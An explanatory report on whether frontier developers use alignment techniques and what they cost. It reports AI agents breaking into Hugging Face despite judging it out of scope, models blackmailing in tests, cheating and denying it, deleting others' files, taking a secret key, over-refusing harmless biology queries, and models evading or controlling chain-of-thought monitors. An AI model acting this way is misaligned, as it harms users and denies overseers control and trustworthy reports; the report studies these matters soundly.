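# Whether frontier AI developers use the best known alignment techniques, and how far alignment can be guaranteed

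## What are the known alignment techniques, and what would it mean to adopt or guarantee them?

AI alignment is research and engineering aimed at making AI systems behave as people intend. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use some alignment techniques daily, while others exist only in research papers. How much protection the techniques give depends on whether frontier developers use them and how reliably they work.

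### How developers make a model, and what they intend

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts a neural network to get better at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the model into an assistant and includes most alignment training.

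"Intended behaviour" is hard to define. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes five things a system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ even in simple cases. If someone tells a model to make a failing software test pass, the model can follow the instruction by deleting the test, even though the person wanted a working program.

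*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes up Gabriel's list and argues that the target of alignment should be fixed beforehand. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so after an accident people can call almost any bad result "unintended". Negligence law similarly judges an act by what was knowable at the time. On this view, a harmful outcome does not prove that a system was misaligned, and a misaligned system may do no harm. In a 2026 incident that meets this stricter standard, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during work for OpenAI. The evaluation organisation METR classed it as a misalignment incident because the agents had recognised that the attack was unintended. One agent wrote that the exploit was out of scope, that the task was impossible and that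 its peers were doing it, then carried on.

A developer can set the target in advance in a behaviour specification. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic intends Claude to act and what Claude should value. In practice, "intended" usually means intended by the developer, and not everyone accepts that developers should choose. Gabriel and a co-author have proposed using principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process.

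### The main techniques

**Preference training** steers a model towards answers that people, or another model, rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) breaks into four steps. First, people write good responses to a set of prompts. Second, the developer trains the pretrained model on those responses. Third, people rank alternative responses to each prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict what people would prefer. Fourth, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the main model towards higher scores. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Another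 variant replaces the human raters with an AI system. According to *Beyond Preferences* (2026), Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method combines such AI feedback with a step in which the model criticises and revises its own answers based on written principles.

All of this relies on raters who can recognise a good answer. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) expect RLHF to fail once models do work so far beyond the raters' skill that the raters can no longer tell whether a statement is true.

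**Training on a behaviour specification** teaches a model what the specification says and the reasons behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains models on its specification, called a constitution, using generated documents about it, fictional stories in which an AI follows it, and sample conversations that a model has rewritten to fit the relevant passage. In one experiment, training on the documents and stories reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%.

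**Deliberative alignment** trains a model to recall the relevant policies in its specification and reason through them before it answers. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary preference training, which works only on the model's end behaviour.

The remaining techniques look for problems that training misses. In **chain-of-thought monitoring**, an automated system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which have to use written text as working memory for any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps. On hard tasks, they therefore have to write out some of their reasoning. On easier tasks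 they often do so anyway, but they don't have to.

Models' written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. However, the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) improved monitorability by training for it explicitly, though it is still unclear how well the gains persist after further training.

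**Interpretability** means examining a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. In one approach, representation engineering, researchers show the model examples of a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of activity that goes with it, and strengthen or suppress that pattern. Such methods could in principle detect a problem that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning.

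**Alignment audits** examine a finished or nearly finished model before release, usually with several methods. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an automated behavioural audit of Anthropic's latest models, checks on model internals and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. An audit ends in a judgement, such as the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with two closely related models in September. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

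### Why "best available" is disputed

Whether developers use the best alignment techniques depends on how the techniques are ranked, and different measures give different rankings. The clearest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to stop an older Claude model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also displayed good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of those to about 1%. A far smaller set, in which the model advises users on their own dilemmas, did as well on the same test and better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

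The ranking also depends on each technique's alignment tax, the loss in capability, money or time that comes with making a model aligned. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not act, was among those with the fewest weaknesses. But Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which is a large alignment tax. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, so it is better evidence that the ranking is unsettled than for any particular order.

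One technique can also undermine another. Korbak and colleagues note that rewarding a model for reasoning in approved ways might make it safer, but might also make its written reasoning a less faithful record of how it reaches its answers, which would weaken monitoring. They leave open which effect matters more. Even specialists in a single technique have changed their minds about how to pursue it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later.

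### Degrees of adoption

Companies can truthfully claim to "use" a technique even though the extent of their use varies widely. At the low end, a company has only tried the technique in research. AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, was at this stage in October 2025, when Dung and Mai wrote that they knew of no demonstration in a highly capable general model.

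The next degree of adoption is use on released models, which is the easiest to document because companies publish something about what they sell. For example, Anthropic states that it post-trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards the values in its constitution. These accounts often give little detail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study of alignment methods, reports that all the leading labs use RLHF but that the exact techniques behind each model are difficult to pin down. Companies can also apply techniques unevenly. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat conversations, although customers were starting to use the models as agents. Kutasov and colleagues largely attribute the blackmail to that gap.

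Fuller adoption would also cover the models a company uses internally. Developers use new models for their own coding and research, often long before release, and some of the worst risks may arise there. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that the Hugging Face incident arose at a much earlier stage of development than the final version, which is what outsiders normally get to test.

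Outside confirmation of a company's practices doesn't change those practices, but it lets others know much more about them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of confidence for such checks. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at the highest level.

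Since then developers have begun to let outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, work inside their companies. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months at OpenAI, following models through training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

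### Degrees of assurance

The word "guarantee" similarly covers a range of assurances. The weakest is a test result, which shows how a model behaved in the cases someone tried.

A statistical bound also covers cases nobody tested. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of the work it will later do, then its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Both conditions are hard to meet, because users bring new kinds of task and attackers search for the cases that break a model. Spelda and Stritecky also argue that any forecast from a sample has to assume something about how errors are distributed, which the tests cannot reveal. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since a model that handles a million tasks a day could then fail a thousand times a day.

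A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, based on tests, bounds and reasoning about the system's design. A safety case based on chain-of-thought monitoring would need to show that the model's written reasoning stays readable and that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing anything down. Developers could not yet build a robust case of this kind in 2025, when *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* set out what was missing.

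The strongest form of guarantee is a mathematical proof. It covers every case that falls under its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of. It needs a formal specification, which states the property to be proved in mathematical language. If the property concerns effects outside the computer, it also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. If either is wrong, the system may still be dangerous even if the proof has no errors. Dung and Mai make this point in a footnote and add that a provably safe system may perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

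### Illustration: five developers

Some simple arithmetic shows how adoption and reliability combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose there are five frontier developers, each adopts a given technique with probability 0.9, and the technique works with probability 0.95 where a developer adopts it. Count a developer that does not adopt it as having a misaligned system. Each developer then ends up with an aligned system with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and all five do with probability

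(0.9 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.46.

Although each probability is high, together they give slightly worse than even odds of success across all five systems. Universal adoption would raise the probability to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A perfect technique with adoption still at 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.59. For 95% confidence in all five systems, each developer would need a probability of success of about 0.99.

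The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one developer's choice or failure doesn't change the odds for the others. That is doubtful, because developers watch each other and use similar methods, and a flaw in a shared method could appear in every company's models at once. The table keeps each developer's probabilities the same and changes only the correlation between developers.

| Assumption | All five aligned | None aligned |
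|---|---|---|
| Adoption and success both independent | 0.46 | 0.00006 |
| Adoption independent; the technique works for everyone or for no one | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Adoption shared as well: all five adopt or none does | 0.855 | 0.145 |

Sharing makes it more likely that every system is aligned, but it also makes a complete failure thousands of times more likely. If a single misaligned system can do irreparable damage, the chance that every system is aligned (middle column) matters more. If sound systems can catch or outweigh a faulty one, the chance of complete failure (right-hand column) matters more. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the second, more hopeful case. When each developer aims at the user's goals and misses through independent random error, the average over enough models comes close to those goals, but errors that are all in the same direction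 do not average out.

The same issue arises when a single company uses several safeguards on one model. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The probability of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1, the same as for one technique, if all ten always fail together. They judge that the techniques easiest to add to current training, including RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses.

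## Which techniques do the leading developers use today?

Anthropic and OpenAI use most of the main alignment techniques on the models they sell. Both do preference training, teach their models a behaviour specification, monitor what agents do and test for misalignment before release. Anthropic also runs monitors based on interpretability. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have described some form of preference training, but they have published less about how they apply the other techniques.

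Almost all of this information comes from the developers, who choose what to disclose. If a company's system card doesn't mention a technique, the company may still use it. A company that reports its failures in detail can also look worse than one that discloses little. Because the public can't see what happens inside AI companies, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three metrics, including one for how well a company oversees its own AI agents.

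### Preference training

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of preference training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, asked which was better, and trained the system towards the preferred behaviour. OpenAI applied the method to InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, in January 2022, and to ChatGPT that November.

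Other developers soon adopted preference training. Meta used it for Llama 2 and Google used it for the first Gemini models, both in 2023. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had described similar training for its R1 model, and xAI for Grok 4. The technique took about five years to get from the first paper to a mass-market product, and perhaps two more to become standard.

### Behaviour specifications

Written specifications spread faster, but to fewer companies. Anthropic published its Constitutional AI method in December 2022 and the list of principles it used for Claude in May 2023. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and described deliberative alignment that December. These two companies still provide the clearest public examples.

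OpenAI now teaches its specification, the Model Spec, largely through examples. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had its September 2026 flagship work through a large and varied set of cases that show how the Model Spec applies in real situations. Other training covered specific difficulties, such as what common sense means for an agent and how to recognise malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they came up in training on other tasks.

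Astra also receives a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI tested this policy in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 18.8% and 8.0%. The policy made less difference to Astra, probably because training had already taught it most of the same caution.

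### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the newest of the widely used techniques. It became practical in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length in writing. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers showed that a second model could catch cheating by reading this reasoning. They also found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to keep cheating while hiding its intentions.

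By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all outside use of Astra that involved tools, which it said required significant computing power. Its monitor reads the user's input, the chain of thought, the model's actions and their results. It then gives each problem a priority, and a problem with the highest priority triggers an immediate alert to the security team. OpenAI was using the technique routinely about eighteen months after it appeared in a research paper.

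A July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, helped set expectations for the rest of the industry. It advised developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

OpenAI has followed the advice on measurement and publication. It built 13 evaluations of monitorability covering 24 test environments. In one type, researchers give the model a hint and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint changed the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets so that others could run the same tests.

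OpenAI published the results for Astra even though they were bad. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Researchers gave the models problems with odd instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to fill its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, and it did so while still answering a history question correctly. A model with this much control might also be able to leave out reasoning that would reveal misbehavior.

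Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. OpenAI told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage while working on an ordinary coding task. Astra almost never got past a specialised monitor that saw the full record, but it sometimes kept the production system from assigning the priority that alerts the security team.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has followed the advice on training and release decisions. OpenAI released Astra because other tests showed that it was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The company also promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it found new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. About eleven weeks later, it released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Citing the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model is even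 better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. He thinks OpenAI has no plan to reverse the trend, although he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage. Outsiders can't tell how close the new model came to OpenAI's limit without knowing where the company set it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also accidentally broken their own rules by exposing chains of thought to the systems that score a model during training, which can make the written reasoning less faithful. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, one of which had already had a separate, much smaller error of the same kind. Redwood estimates that a reliable check would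 have taken one person a couple of weeks. It notes that Anthropic's safety argument at the time did not depend much on chain-of-thought monitoring, so the company may have taken more care elsewhere.

Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem, but OpenAI later reported similar accidents with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its policy is still to avoid scoring chains of thought.

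Following that policy may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant scoring of this kind took place for Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to more basic causes. Better text prediction and some changes in model design can let models solve more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. If they are right, a developer could follow all of the advice on measurement and training and still lose much of the technique's value.

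### Monitors based on interpretability

The decline of written reasoning is one reason Anthropic has begun to monitor its models' internal activity. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate this activity into text. Anthropic used such a tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found that the model had suspected it was being tested but had not written this down.

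This counts as adoption, since the monitors run on deployed models. But Lindsey's team does not think the monitors are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also uses interpretability after something has gone wrong, to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and why.

OpenAI appears to be at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it said it was investigating alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring, including monitoring of internal activity. Its production monitor for Astra relied on the written record of reasoning and actions.

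### Testing before release

Both companies test their models for misalignment before release, and OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass alignment evaluations before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. Two of OpenAI's tests check whether a model tries to get round an obstacle. In one, another model has just refused permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model meets an ordinary warning or an access error, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI created both tests after Astra's training had finished, so it could not have trained Astra on them.

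OpenAI also tries to predict how a model will behave in everyday use. It takes records of past coding work by its employees, has the new model do the last step and simulates the responses of any tools the model calls. A monitor then looks for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 such cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

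These results suggest an improvement, but evaluation awareness makes them harder to interpret. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which had three days to examine Astra, found such signs in about half of its samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

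Audits can miss serious problems. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also could not find a single root cause in the model's training, but it found that the kind of biased reasoning involved had become less common in its newer models.

### The Hugging Face incident

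Even when a technique produces a warning, someone has to notice it and act. In July 2026, AI agents working for OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was already using automated monitors on its employees' coding sessions and many of its training runs. The agents' reasoning was also readable, but the company missed warning signs that had been visible since May.

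After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including during evaluations and training. The system now alerts people who can stop the work. So before July, OpenAI was using chain-of-thought monitoring, but not everywhere it was needed.

Anthropic had a similar gap. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its recent tests for cases in which a model had escaped its test environment. It also built a classifier that watches for escape attempts as they happen, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Even so, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case from the company's August 2026 report in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring.

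### What outsiders have measured

Outside assessments rely less on a company's own account, but each covers only part of the question. Some grade what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

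The findings on loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human oversight, are the most relevant to alignment. Stelling and colleagues found the planned safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research questions instead of specific measures. Many of the commitments also contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written frameworks and did not check whether companies do more or less than they promise.

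The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades companies on more than thirty indicators in six areas, including their frameworks, governance and research. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. The overall grade combines so many indicators that it shows little about any one technique.

METR got closer to actual practice in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of whether AI agents could start operating without permission inside the companies. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. This is encouraging, but an agent that misbehaves often enough would still sometimes escape detection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real cases in which agents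 deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively.

Other outsiders test the models directly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

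The security company Gray Swan launched a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December. Researchers measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

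| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published the most about their alignment training. Their techniques may explain the difference. OpenAI's penalties for cheating during training are a plausible cause of its low scores, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't simply train on them.

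But the scores are weak evidence about which techniques developers have adopted, because they vary widely even within one company. One of the three Google models cheated almost eight times as often as another. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Google may have improved its training since then, or put more alignment work into its larger models, or the more capable models may have less need to cheat. Gray Swan's measurements of behaviour are compatible with any of these explanations. Separating them would require training the same model with and without a given technique, as Kutasov and colleagues did at Anthropic, and only the developer can do that with a closed model.

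A single test can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extremely difficult cybersecurity problems with a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But when the AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity problems without specifying whether internet access was allowed, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

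## What does an alignment technique cost the developer who uses it?

Cost is one of the main reasons a company might not use an alignment technique that works. Researchers call this cost the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or favouring algorithms that are already easy to align.

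*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's early work on preference training, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. Development costs include researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. A delay hurts the company more when its rivals are close.

After a model is deployed, a monitor uses computing power for every conversation it checks, and a cautious model may refuse harmless requests. A technique can also rule out some ways of training a model, which is easy to overlook because it never appears in a budget.

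### Lost capability

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it found that preference training made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for short passages and translating French into English (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It reduced these declines by continuing to train the model on some of the original pretraining text while using a reward model to train it towards answers that people liked.

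This helped on every test without making raters like the answers less. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 at choosing the ending of a passage, but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation. A simpler remedy, a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, worked less well because it significantly lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

The two main stages of training for the largest InstructGPT model added less than 2% to the computing used to train GPT-3. They took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second. Labor added to the cost. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and Leike has estimated that preference training made up 5–20% of the model's total cost once engineering and research are included.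 Ouyang and colleagues considered this a low tax, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) later looked more closely at what models forget. The researchers repeatedly had a small open model write several answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense reasoning first improved and then got worse.

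Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the model. All of them reduced the reward somewhat. The best trade-off usually came from model averaging, which sets each of the numbers that make up the network somewhere between its values before and after preference training. This takes almost no extra computation, and the developer can choose how close to stay to the original values.

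Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 1,000 examples of refusals, comparing two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about why to refuse. They measured accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

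| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but left it less capable than it had been before reasoning training. This safety training took only about ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so a technique can greatly reduce capability even when it needs little computing. The results varied between models. A second model trained on SafeChain lost only one percentage point on the science test, but its rate of harmful answers fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer.

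These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose, because Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, after reasoning training had finished. DeepSeek instead reports training its R1 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in a final stage.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, show how such joint training can avoid much of the conflict. They define the safety tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training, and count it as zero if the score rises. At each training step, their method works out one small change to the model that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

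*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

This removes only the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 1), the corrected change is (0, 1). The correction is exact only for very small steps, and it discards some of the safety training. To limit that loss, Sun and colleagues choose reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with safety. In models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, their method improved safety and reduced unnecessary refusals without reducing general reasoning ability.

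*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that protects a model's reasoning during safety training by freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

A theory of the tax would help to predict which losses researchers can eliminate. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. If the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, a developer can increase safety without affecting capability at all. The more they overlap, the less room there is. Young's tax rate, *τ*, measures the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. With capability held fixed, the largest possible gain in safety is

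*B*√(1 − *τ*),

where *B* is how far training may move the model. For a single capability at an angle of 60° to safety, *τ* is 0.25, and the developer can still get about 87% of the maximum gain for free.

Young divides the overlap into two parts. One exists because a model has to pack many unrelated features into limited space, and it should shrink as models get larger, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. The other comes from a real connection between safety and a capability, and larger models will still have it. Developers could distinguish the two by plotting the tax on each task against model size. Young derives this prediction mathematically but does not test it, and the theory depends on the assumption about directions.

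### Running costs and refusals

Some of the best figures from real use are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

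The new version first checks the model's internal activity, which takes little extra computing because the model produces that activity anyway. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. This cut the extra computing to about 1%, and in a month of real traffic the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. For a service with 10 million harmless queries a day, that would mean about 5,000 unnecessary refusals instead of 38,000. Anthropic reduced the tax here through research, which is Christiano's second approach.

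Refusals can be far more common in specialised work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, compared with 6.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet and Opus also refused to assess most of the toxins (82.8% and 76.4%), so Sonnet was much more cautious than Opus about harmless sequences but not clearly more cautious about dangerous ones. Refusing to assess a toxin also makes a model less useful here, because the user is trying to find hazards.

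### Limits on training

To keep chain-of-thought monitoring useful, a developer may have to give up some changes that would make its models cheaper or more capable. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that changes in training or model design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Developers pay for every word a model writes, so shorter reasoning saves money, but it can also be less readable and complete. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes an experiment that trained an open model from OpenAI to reason more briefly. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for readability and completeness, and the average score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. A further stage of training, which a developer would also have to pay for, recovered 56.3% of that loss but gave up 19.8% of the savings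 in length. On competition mathematics, the same training recovered only 23.6% of the loss and gave up more than a quarter of the savings.

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, a developer can sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

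OpenAI's policy of not scoring chains of thought also has a drawback. When a model reasons about cheating, the most direct response is to penalise that reasoning, and the policy rules this out.

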